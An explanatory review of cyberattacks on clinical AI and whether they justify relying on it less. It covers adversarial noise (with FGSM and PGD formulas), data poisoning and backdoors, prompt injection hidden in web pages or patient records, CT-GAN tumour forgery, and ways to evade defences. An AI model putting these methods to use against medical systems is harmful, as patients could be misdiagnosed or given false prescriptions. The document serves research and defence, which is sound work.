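# Cyberattacks on AI in medicine, and whether they are a reason not to rely on it

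## How clinical AI can be attacked, and the argument against relying on it

Clinical AI is software built on machine learning whose output informs or carries out a step in a patient's care. A training procedure extracts the rules for recognising a tumour or answering a question from a large collection of examples, rather than programmers writing them, and stores the result in a file of numbers called the model. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, has authorised more than 1,600 AI-based devices. Most of them work on images. In January, when the list had just passed 1,300, radiology accounted for 1,039 tools, or nearly 80%, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals*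 (2026).

Like other software, clinical AI can be attacked. Someone may alter its inputs, corrupt its training data, give it instructions its operators never intended, or shut it down. Some people conclude that medicine should rely on AI less, where reliance means letting an AI output settle or materially shape a clinical decision. Others conclude that hospitals need better security engineering. Who is right depends on facts about attackers, doctors and defences, and on how much good the software does.

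### Three kinds of clinical AI

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, a score or an outline. A common example is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia, which the radiologist sees beside the image.

A language model takes text and produces text. A doctor may ask one to summarise forty pages of notes before an appointment, or to say whether two drugs interact. Many medical versions use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model looks up documents, such as guidelines or journal articles, and bases its answer on them.

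An agent is usually a language model with permission to take actions such as opening a record, placing an order or renewing a prescription. For example, when a patient asks for another three months of blood pressure tablets, the software checks the record and issues the renewal. Utah has a pilot of this kind of renewal system, and it has already made people uneasy. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found Reddit users worrying that a cleverly worded message could override such a system's safeguards.

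The boundaries between these kinds of AI are loose, since some models take in an image and write a report about it. For security, they differ in how much stands between the output and the patient. A false summary does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas a fully autonomous agent's false output is already an action. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that proposed sorting them along two axes. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the first as the degree and independence of the device's activity and the second as the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example from the low end of the first axis and prescribing medication as one from the high end.

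### The path of a chest scan

When a patient has a chest X-ray, the scanner saves the image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. The file also holds details such as the type of examination. It travels over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores images and sends them to doctors' screens.

Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe what happens next at working hospitals. Their platform, which six Canadian institutions have installed, checks the PACS for new studies, usually every 60 seconds. It uses the DICOM details to find studies that match its rules, copies them to a local server and runs the appropriate model. The result goes back into the PACS as a structured report or an outline laid over the image, and the doctor opens it in a familiar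 viewer. The models in live use interpret X-ray video of the heart's arteries. The platform can also run MedGemma 1.5, an open model that drafts written reports on chest X-rays, but Kadoury and colleagues say they have not shown this model to be ready for clinical use.

An attacker could intervene at six points along this path.

The earliest target is the training data, which an attacker may corrupt years before the patient arrives. The next is the model file, which the hospital often gets from someone else. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) lists threats including a model file with hidden code and compromised open-source software that the system depends on.

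The third point of attack is the input. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), an attacker might manipulate the image before the model receives it, break into the equipment that processes images, or modify the data in transit. None of these requires tampering with the AI itself. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) name the PACS server as a possible entry point for an attack on MammoScreen, a breast cancer detection product.

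If the model looks up guidelines or earlier reports before it drafts its text, those documents are a fourth point of attack. The fifth is the output, because the PACS carries the result to the doctor and anyone who can write to the archive could change a correct report. The last is availability, since an attacker who disables the PACS, the network or the server that runs the model leaves the doctor with no AI result.

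The order is not strict, because hospitals may feed data from a model's use back into its training. Kadoury and colleagues note that doctors' corrections to an outline can be used to retrain the model. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), includes the same loop in its general architecture. Someone who can tamper with current records may therefore also be able to affect later versions of the model.

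### Security goals and threat models

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system's behaviour, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

Theft of patient data violates confidentiality. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 intrusion at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, affected 192.7 million people and cost 2.4 billion dollars. AI may worsen the problem by giving hospitals and companies a reason to collect more data. But stealing a record does not by itself change a diagnosis, and hospitals without AI also have records to steal. The case for relying less on AI output rests mainly on attacks that change the output (integrity)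 or remove it (availability).

Whether such an attack is plausible depends on the threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what they know. The attacker might be a patient who wants a stronger painkiller and can only type into a chatbot, or a criminal group with a stolen password to the hospital network. A defence against the patient may do nothing to stop the criminal group.

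The standard terms for how much an attacker knows about a model come from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. Researchers use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst possible adversary, while NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical. Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. A 90% success rate through an ordinary chat window indicates a more practical threat than the same rate with full knowledge of the model.

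### The main types of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice, because the attacker calculates which pixel changes will move the model's score in the desired direction. Finlayson and colleagues applied the technique to medical images in a 2019 paper.

Data poisoning means planting false or altered material in a model's training data. The attacker need not be near the hospital, and the model is damaged before anyone installs it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Someone who plants a backdoor through the training data must reach the system twice, once to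 insert the behaviour and once to present the trigger. An attacker who controls the model file can instead alter the model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

A prompt injection is text or image content that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data in the same form. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or may hide the instruction in something the system will later process for someone else (indirect injection). *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes how researchers placed an invisible instruction in a web page, which Microsoft's assistant followed when a user asked for a summary of the page. An attacker could also hide such an instruction in a note in a patient's record.

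False documents can mislead a RAG system even if they contain no instructions. If the collection it searches includes a fabricated guideline, the model may faithfully summarise it. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer* (2025) simulates this kind of poisoning in medical systems that retrieve both images and text.

Attacks that make an AI tool unavailable are often the least specialised. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, stops the tool along with everything else on the network. In other attacks, specific to machine learning, the attacker submits inputs that make the model use so much time or power that other users cannot get an answer.

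### Attack, error and bias

Clinical AI also fails when nobody is attacking it. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, 92 of the 607 jobs that Kadoury and colleagues' platform ran at the Montreal Heart Institute failed, all because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. Of the 638 ratings from doctors there, 140 were negative, and 41 of the complaints concerned a missed clinically relevant finding. Clinical AI can also be biased. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, give the example of skin cancer software trained almost entirely on images of fair-skinned people, so others may not benefit from it.

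Ordinary errors occur where the model happens to be weak, and a hospital can estimate their frequency by testing the model on enough patients. An attacker chooses the patient, the moment and the direction of the error, and can try again if a defence blocks the first attempt. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary scans may therefore fail on nearly every scan that a skilled attacker prepares. Attacks can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors afterwards. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse-event reports for AI devices in which more than 80% of events involved missing or faulty data capture, and deliberately injected false data could look much the same.

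### The argument against reliance

People often argue that doctors should not depend on medical AI because hackers can fool it. In full, this argument has four premises, and all of them must hold for the conclusion to follow.

1. Attackers can change the output of clinical AI or take it away.
2. Realistic attackers have the access, the skill and the motive to do so.
3. Neither clinicians nor technical defences reliably stop the harm.
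4. The expected harm exceeds what patients would lose if medicine used AI less.

Therefore, medicine should limit its reliance on clinical AI.

For any one use of AI, such as flagging urgent chest X-rays, the premises combine into a rough comparison:

*a × s × u × H > B*

*a* is the expected number of serious attempts in a year, *s* is the share of attempts that change or remove the output, *u* is the share of those successes that nobody catches in time, and *H* is the average harm from each uncaught success. *B* is the benefit patients would lose that year if AI were used less, after subtracting the harm from its ordinary mistakes. The first premise concerns *s*, the second *a* and the third *u*; the fourth is the inequality. Since the left side is a product, a very small value for any one factor can make the argument fail unless *H* is very large. *H* should count only the harm that less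 reliance would prevent, which excludes harm from ransomware attacks that would have shut down a hospital even if it had no AI tools.

Most research on attacks measures *s*, and much less is known about *a*. Rahi and colleagues compiled a list of 44 threat groups, malware families and campaigns that have targeted healthcare, including ransomware crews and state-sponsored spies, and argue that these adversaries can reach clinical AI with the techniques they already use. Twelve of the 44 log in with valid accounts, which leaves few traces. But Rahi and colleagues mapped known techniques onto AI systems and did not record attacks on them, and they note that threat models for clinical AI rest primarily on laboratory demonstrations. Mitra and colleagues examined the models in 15 AI devices and known weaknesses in connected equipment, and judged 11 of the devices susceptible to false input data,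 which is evidence about access. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives insurance fraud as a motive, since a misled model might approve a false claim.

The third premise covers people as well as machines. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, could lead a doctor to accept a manipulated result. NIST notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published technical defences, and that the widely used algorithms have no mathematical proof of security. A defence can still be good enough for a particular threat model without such a proof.

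Sparrow and Hatherley give reasons both for and against the fourth premise. They write that an incompetent or malicious doctor might harm dozens of patients, whereas the mistakes of one widely used AI may affect hundreds of thousands, and that doctors who have lost the skill to work without it will be slower to notice. But they also hold that where machines get better outcomes than people at the same task, doctors will be obliged to defer to them. Using less AI would then harm patients too, and Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, frames the comparison as one patient's choice between treatment with AI and treatment without it.

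"Limit reliance" can mean quite different policies. The broadest is to do without clinical AI, which is justified only if the inequality holds for nearly every use. A narrower policy restricts AI to certain tasks, for instance by allowing it to sort a radiologist's queue but not to prescribe. This policy is justified if the inequality holds just for the forbidden tasks, and something like the FDA's two axes could help decide which tasks those are.

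Others would use clinical AI only once it meets security requirements. Mitra and colleagues want manufacturers to build security in from the design stage. They report that manufacturers described no security assessment, or an inadequate one, for over 65% of the AI devices whose public summaries they inspected. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that November 2025 guidance from a coalition of more than 400 US healthcare organisations also calls for secure-by-design defences against poisoning and adversarial attacks. People who hold this view can accept that today's systems are vulnerable and still deny that *u* must stay high.

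Ten cases supply evidence on the premises, some on more than one.

| Case | Premises | Question at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to medical images | 1, 2 | Can tiny alterations reverse a diagnosis, and how much must the attacker know? |
| Forged and altered scans | 1, 2, 3 | Can an intruder in a hospital network deceive both radiologists and AI? |
| Misinformation in training data | 1, 2, 3 | How little false text does it take, and do standard tests reveal it? |
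| Hidden instructions and false documents | 1, 3 | Do medical language models follow them, and do safeguards help? |
| Utah's prescription renewals | 1, 3 | Could manipulating the AI lead to an actual prescription? |
| Ransomware in hospitals | 1, 2, 4 | What happens to care when the tools vanish? |
| Doctors and manipulated advice | 3 | Do clinicians notice? |
| US and EU security rules | 3 | Can regulation make defences dependable? |
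| Breast screening with AI | 4 | What would patients lose without it? |
| Warning patients about attacks | 4 | Should patients weigh the risk themselves? |

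## Small changes to images that reverse an AI diagnosis

In April 2018, researchers at Harvard and MIT posted a preprint of *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which describes attacks on three medical image classifiers. They built the classifiers themselves, modelling them on well-known published systems. One looked for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Another looked for pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and the third looked for melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard network first trained to recognise everyday objects.

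For the white-box attack, the researchers calculated the changes using the model they were attacking. For the black-box attack, they trained a second model of the same design, found changes that fooled it, and gave the altered images to the original. This often works because separately trained models tend to share weaknesses, which is called transferability. No pixel could change by more than 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps of grey from black to white if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The researchers judged these changes invisible to people. They also tried a visible patch, a patterned sticker pasted over part of the image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

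| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Attack patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

There were only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0% means the attack reversed every diagnosis. The patch is easy to see, but one patch works on any image, so the attacker doesn't need to obtain the patient's scan beforehand. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist sticking one to a camera lens.

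The black-box figures come from attacks in which the attackers did not have the model but knew its design, which is closer to a grey-box attack by NIST's definitions. The preprint argues that real attackers would often know as much, because nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers were adapted from the same few networks.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier is a linear one. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score *z*. It then converts the score into a probability of disease:

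*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Suppose that the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and that an attacker may change each pixel by 1/255, a single step of grey. The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score upwards. The total effect is

50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

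If the original image had a 27% probability of disease, its score was −0.99. The altered image has a score of 0.97, or a probability of 72.6%. With a 50% cut-off, a healthy patient now gets a positive result.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, the score would typically change by about 0.009 and the probability would stay at about 27%. This is why a model can work well on a grainy scan and still fail on an image with no visible flaws.

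Deep networks are not linear, but close to any given image they behave roughly as if they were. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the model's error. Let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the loss, a measure of how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an image *x* whose true label is *y*. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the worst direction:

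*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here ε (epsilon) is the most that any pixel may change. Applied to the linear classifier, this formula gives exactly the attack in the example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, usually with a smaller step size α:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

After each step, the correction Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Repeating the step helps because the gradient changes as the image changes. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps for their invisible attacks.

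Changing pixels by a single grey level can be enough to mislead real models too. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that an ε of 0.004, or about 1/255, has cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* notes that linear models are also vulnerable, so using simpler models would not solve the problem.

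### Pathology slides and foundation models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at tissue under a microscope, and software can now do some of this from digital slides. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained models to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen. They measured performance by AUROC, which for two classes is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the model ranks every such pair in the wrong order.

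One study compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts the image into patches and weighs them all against each other. Without an attack, they scored about the same, 0.960 and 0.958. A white-box PGD attack with an ε of 0.0015 reduced the ResNet's score to 0.429 but the transformer's only to 0.827. On a harder task, classifying stomach cancer, the same attack reduced the ResNet's score from 0.782 to 0.000. These changes were far too small to see. A doctor began to notice noise at an ε of 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer, roughly a hundred times as much, although only one doctor was tested, on versions of three image tiles.

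Attacks succeeded much less often without access to the model's internals. The study tested one such black-box attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image. At the same ε, it succeeded on 24% of tiles against the ResNet and 3% against the transformer, compared with 50% and 14% for PGD. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend that pathology products use transformers, but when they raised ε to 0.1, every model failed badly, including the transformer.

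More recent work suggests that the choice of network gives little protection against a stronger attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt for particular tasks. Most pathology foundation models are vision transformers. The researchers made one fixed pattern that could be added to any slide, rather than calculating new noise for each image. They optimised it to scramble the features, which are the numbers the model converts an image into before the image is classified. Making the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes.

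Wang and colleagues created the pattern with full access to the model UNI2-h, and it reduced that model's accuracy at recognising types of bowel tissue from 97.37% to 12.27%. The same pattern also reduced the accuracy of models they had not used to create it, from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise with the same limit on pixel changes had a negligible effect. However, that limit was 20 steps out of 255, about 50 times the ε at which the transformer remained accurate in 2022. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they found that weaker, less visible patterns reduced accuracy less.

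Diagnosing a patient takes more than recognising tissue in a small patch. When Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides, its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though they had made the pattern using the system's own image encoder. On one important question, whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. This loss is serious, but much smaller than the patch results alone would suggest.

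Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked models that write about images. Their black-box attack leaves the diseased area alone and changes only the background, by up to 16 steps out of 255, to draw the model's attention away from the disease. They calculated the changes on four freely available image models and tested them on six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025. In one example, the report on a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan.

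It is hard to tell from the main results how often this would happen in practice, because they are grades rather than shares of patients misdiagnosed. A language model graded each wrong answer, giving higher grades to subtle and believable errors. The average grade was 0.79 for the open model InternVL and a little under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, where any wrong label counted as a success, the attack worked more than 90% of the time against one medical model. A smaller change to the image, limited to 4 steps, was less effective and lowered the grade for another open model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.74 to 0.43.

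Some of these models are fragile even without an attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of image corruption, 28 of them specific to medicine, and found that performance on questions about images dropped by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by less than 20% for the medical models. A hospital would have reason to reject a model that fails on ordinary poor-quality images, regardless of the risk of attack.

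### Altered mammograms shown to radiologists

When an attacker adds invisible noise to an image, the radiologist can still see the original tumour, so an AI result of "normal" may look wrong. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* and tested an attack that instead changes what the picture shows. Using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, they trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from those with cancer. The generators were not limited to changing each pixel by a few shades of grey. An attacker would need access to the patient's images and a trained generator, which the researchers think might be trained on mammograms from elsewhere.

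A breast cancer classifier misdiagnosed altered versions of 69.1% of the images it had originally got right. Removing signs of cancer from an image fooled it in 42 of 44 cases, while adding them fooled it in 209 of 319. The classifier was not especially good to begin with, as it had recognised only 44 of the 74 real cancers.

"Fooled" may be the wrong word here. If somebody has painted a convincing tumour into a mammogram, a classifier that reports a tumour is classifying the image correctly. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 when the researchers scored it on what the altered images appeared to show, compared with 0.82 on the real ones. A doctor working without AI would receive the same altered file. This kind of attack is therefore a weaker reason to rely less on AI than invisible noise, which only a machine misreads. Later work on forged CT scans tests this point more directly.

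The radiologists did not do well either. Five of them were tested on a mixture of real and altered mammograms, and individually they identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The researchers then showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences marked in a third image, and tested them again. The results were mixed. One reader's detection rate rose from 51% to 65%, but her accuracy on real mammograms fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced reader got worse at finding fakes.

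This experiment does not give a value for *u*, the share of successful attacks that nobody catches. The readers were looking for fakes, which radiologists do not normally do, and did not have to diagnose anything. But they lacked the earlier scans and clinical notes that might have made a new or missing tumour look suspicious.

### Insurance fraud and other motives

An attack also requires someone with a motive. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, including members of the original team, looked for motives mainly in American medical billing. They point out that insurers already use software, increasingly based on machine learning, to find suspicious claims, and that doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to get past it. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided,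 is widespread. Other practices are less clearly wrong. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers would probably refuse to pay, but to bill instead for its component conditions, such as high blood pressure.

Their main example is an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier gives a positive result. A dishonest clinic might begin by sending photographs of somebody else's melanoma. If the insurer started checking that each photograph belonged to the right patient, the clinic could add invisible noise to a genuine photograph of the patient's harmless mole. It would do best to choose borderline cases, where experts disagree and a human reviewer could not prove that anything was wrong. The underlying fraud is real. The earlier preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced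 to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

A clinic altering its own images to get an insurer to pay is a more plausible attack than a stranger breaking into a hospital to alter one person's scan. The clinic already has the images and makes money each time, and the doctor, who would otherwise be most likely to catch the error, is the attacker. But this supports only a narrow argument against relying on medical AI. The insurer uses the AI to decide whether to pay, and without it would still face inflated billing codes and swapped photographs. The harm to patients comes from unnecessary surgery, which some doctors performed before classifiers existed.

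The *Science* article describes other motives. A drug company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment if a regulator accepted an algorithm's measurements as evidence that the drug worked. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs opioids might insert particular phrases into her record to keep an insurer's model from denying them. The preprint adds that insurers themselves could alter images of mild disease to avoid paying for treatment.

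All of these were predictions, and the *Science* article says nobody had yet found sophisticated attacks of this kind in healthcare. Judging by Rahi and colleagues' work, the evidence for *a* had improved little by 2026.

### When to act, and against whom

Finlayson and colleagues considered whether regulators should keep algorithms out of use until they pass a test of resilience to these attacks. They thought this might do more harm than good, because the algorithms could improve care for millions of people and adequate resilience was not close. The best-known paper on these attacks therefore rejects the argument against reliance at its fourth premise.

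They were less sure about when to act. Early internet engineers often put off problems until they understood them better, which the article calls the procrastination principle. Acting early could make medical systems safer, but it could also lock in rules aimed at the wrong threats. As a modest first step, the article proposes that the device that captures an image should store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so an investigator can later check whether somebody altered the image between the camera and the algorithm. Existing US laboratory rules could be extended to require this.

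Tom Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that much of what the article treats as attack is people correcting bad decisions by machines. He calls these corrections workarounds, meaning inputs designed to make a model get a case right that it would otherwise get wrong. For example, he cites a study of welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter clients' details so that an automated system's decisions would be closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law. Researchers can easily tell a workaround from an attack in a laboratory because they know the correct label, but in a clinic the correct label is often unknown. If experts cannot agree whether a mole is cancerous, nobody can say whether a doctor who changed the input caused an error or corrected one.

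Slee therefore objects to the hashes. He thinks they would stop workarounds along with fraud, reduce doctors to supervised data entry, and leave insurers free to deny claims unfairly. He also criticises procrastination, but for the opposite reason to someone who fears stifling innovation. Controls on these systems will be necessary and expensive, so *B* in the inequality is smaller than it looks, and a hospital that ignores the cost of the controls will overestimate how much money AI saves.

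Slee is right that the opioid example is hard to call an attack without knowing whether the doctor or the model was correct. His objection to hashes is weaker for images. A hash detects changes made after the picture was taken, so a doctor can still choose the camera angle, the words in the notes or the billing codes, which is how most workarounds would happen. A doctor who secretly adds noise to a photograph also leaves a false result in the patient's record, where another doctor may rely on it. However, the preprint acknowledges that a hash cannot detect a patch on the lens, because the patch is there when the camera takes the picture.

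### Adversarial training

The most common technical defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers anyway. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small even after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

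In practice, developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD, so every round of training includes an attack and takes longer. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that this training worked well for their kidney cancer ResNet. Under the attack that had reduced the ordinary version's AUROC to 0.429, the retrained version scored 0.932, and retraining lowered the AUROC on unaltered images only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.954. It worked less well for stomach cancer, where the AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.782 to 0.754 and the strongest of the three attacks still reduced it to 0.595.

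This protection makes the model less accurate for patients whose scans nobody attacks. For example, if robust training lowered accuracy by one percentage point in a service that sees 10,000 patients a year, it would cause 100 extra errors a year. The training would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than those errors caused. Without a good estimate of *a*, a hospital cannot do this calculation properly. For a service that attackers have little reason to target, the less robust model could well be safer.

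Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried an attack called AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. Depending on its strength, it succeeded in 56% to 69% of attempts against the ordinary ResNet and 69% to 76% against the retrained one. Raising ε to 0.1 also defeated the defence, as PGD then succeeded more often against the retrained ResNet than against the ordinary one.

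Pramana, Jaya and Wijaya (2025) say in *SafeMed-R1* that standard adversarial training often worsens the written reasoning of models that combine images and text. Their alternative is to attack the model while it learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). The resulting model was 84.45% accurate under attack on a large set of medical image questions, an improvement of 59 percentage points.

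### Certified robustness

A measured accuracy of 84.45% applies to the attacks that the researchers tried. Certified robustness means a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Pramana and colleagues obtain theirs by randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the most common answer. A small change by an attacker can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. With two possible answers, the guarantee covers any change smaller than

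*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the winning answer's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *R* limits the total change, calculated by squaring the change in every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies give the same answer, *R* is about 0.32. The attack in the worked example changed 50,176 pixels by one step of grey each, so its total size is 224/255, or 0.88, and the guarantee does not cover it. More noise would increase *R* for the same vote, but a σ of 0.25 already means typical changes of about 64 steps of grey, which could hide a faint abnormality. As accuracy falls, the votes become closer, which reduces *R*. Smoothing also requires running the model many times for each scan.

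The guarantee was not meant to cover attacks such as a visible patch or an inserted tumour, which are usually far larger than *R*. It also certifies only that an answer is stable, so if the model was wrong about the original image, the certificate covers the wrong answer.

### Detecting altered images

A hospital could try to detect altered images and set them aside instead of making the model resistant to them. This doesn't affect accuracy on genuine scans unless one is flagged by mistake. According to *LatAtk*, a 2025 paper on a newer attack, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that medical images need smaller changes than everyday photographs to fool a model, but that the changes are easier to detect because they spread well outside the diseased area. The newer attack therefore concentrates its changes on the lesion.

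Wang and colleagues trained a small network to recognise their own noise patterns. It caught 99.66% of attacked images and correctly passed 98.69% of clean ones. But about 131 of every 10,000 clean images would still set off an alarm, so if attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will be false. Their larger network would reduce the 131 to 48.

An attacker who knows about a defence can also design an attack to get past it. Wang and colleagues showed this with a simpler defence, a filter that blurs each image slightly before the model analyses it. The blurring removed most of the effect of the original pattern, but it also removed detail that pathologists need. The researchers then took the filter into account when calculating a new pattern, and accuracy fell sharply again on all seven models. The same approach might work against a detector.

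When an alarm does occur, they propose scanning the glass slide again. If the new scan is clean, somebody probably altered the file after the first scan. If it is not, the scanner or the slide itself may be at fault. They also want a pathologist to examine the tissue and reject any AI result that does not match it. This is a good safeguard against invisible noise, because the tissue still looks the same, provided the pathologist does not simply defer to the machine.

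## Forged and altered scans that deceive both doctors and AI

Two years before Zhou and colleagues published their altered mammograms, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues automated the same kind of forgery for lung CT scans in *CT-GAN* (2019). They tested the forged scans on three radiologists and a cancer-screening AI. With a hospital's permission, they also broke into its radiology network to see whether an attacker could reach the scans.

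### How CT-GAN adds or removes a tumour

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that form a three-dimensional image. A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, whereas the best image generators of the time could handle about two million pixels. CT-GAN avoids this limit by regenerating only a small cube of the scan.

An attacker can forge or alter scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to catch more fakes and the generator to produce fakes that are harder to catch. After training, the attacker keeps only the generator.

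During training, CT-GAN's generator receives a cube of lung, 32 voxels along each side, with the middle blanked out, and fills the gap. The discriminator also receives the surrounding tissue, so a convincing filling must connect to nearby airways and lung walls. Mirsky and colleagues trained two pairs of generator and discriminator. They trained one pair only on cubes containing nodules 10 to 16 mm across, large enough to suggest cancer, so it learned to fill any gap with a large nodule. They trained the other only on cubes containing harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it learned to fill the gap with healthy-looking lung.

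To alter a patient's scan, the software chooses a location, cuts out a cube, replaces the middle and pastes the cube back. Resizing the cube in the process blurs it slightly, so the software adds grain to match the rest of the scan. It can insert up to four nodules, or keep removing them until none larger than 3 mm remains. The software needs no human guidance and alters a scan in milliseconds, which matters because a radiologist may read the scan as soon as the scanner has finished.

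The attack did not need unusual resources. The researchers used 888 lung scans from a free public collection, and each pair of networks took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

### Three radiologists and 100 scans

The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. Each read 100 scans, 70 altered and 30 authentic, and spent about ten minutes on each. They read the first 80 without knowing the purpose of the experiment or that anybody had altered the scans. The researchers then told them about the attack and asked them to look for fakes in the remaining 20. The table gives the share of altered scans that each radiologist misdiagnosed, according to Mirsky and colleagues.

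| Alteration | Radiologists, not warned | Radiologists, warned | Screening AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% | 100% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% | 100% |

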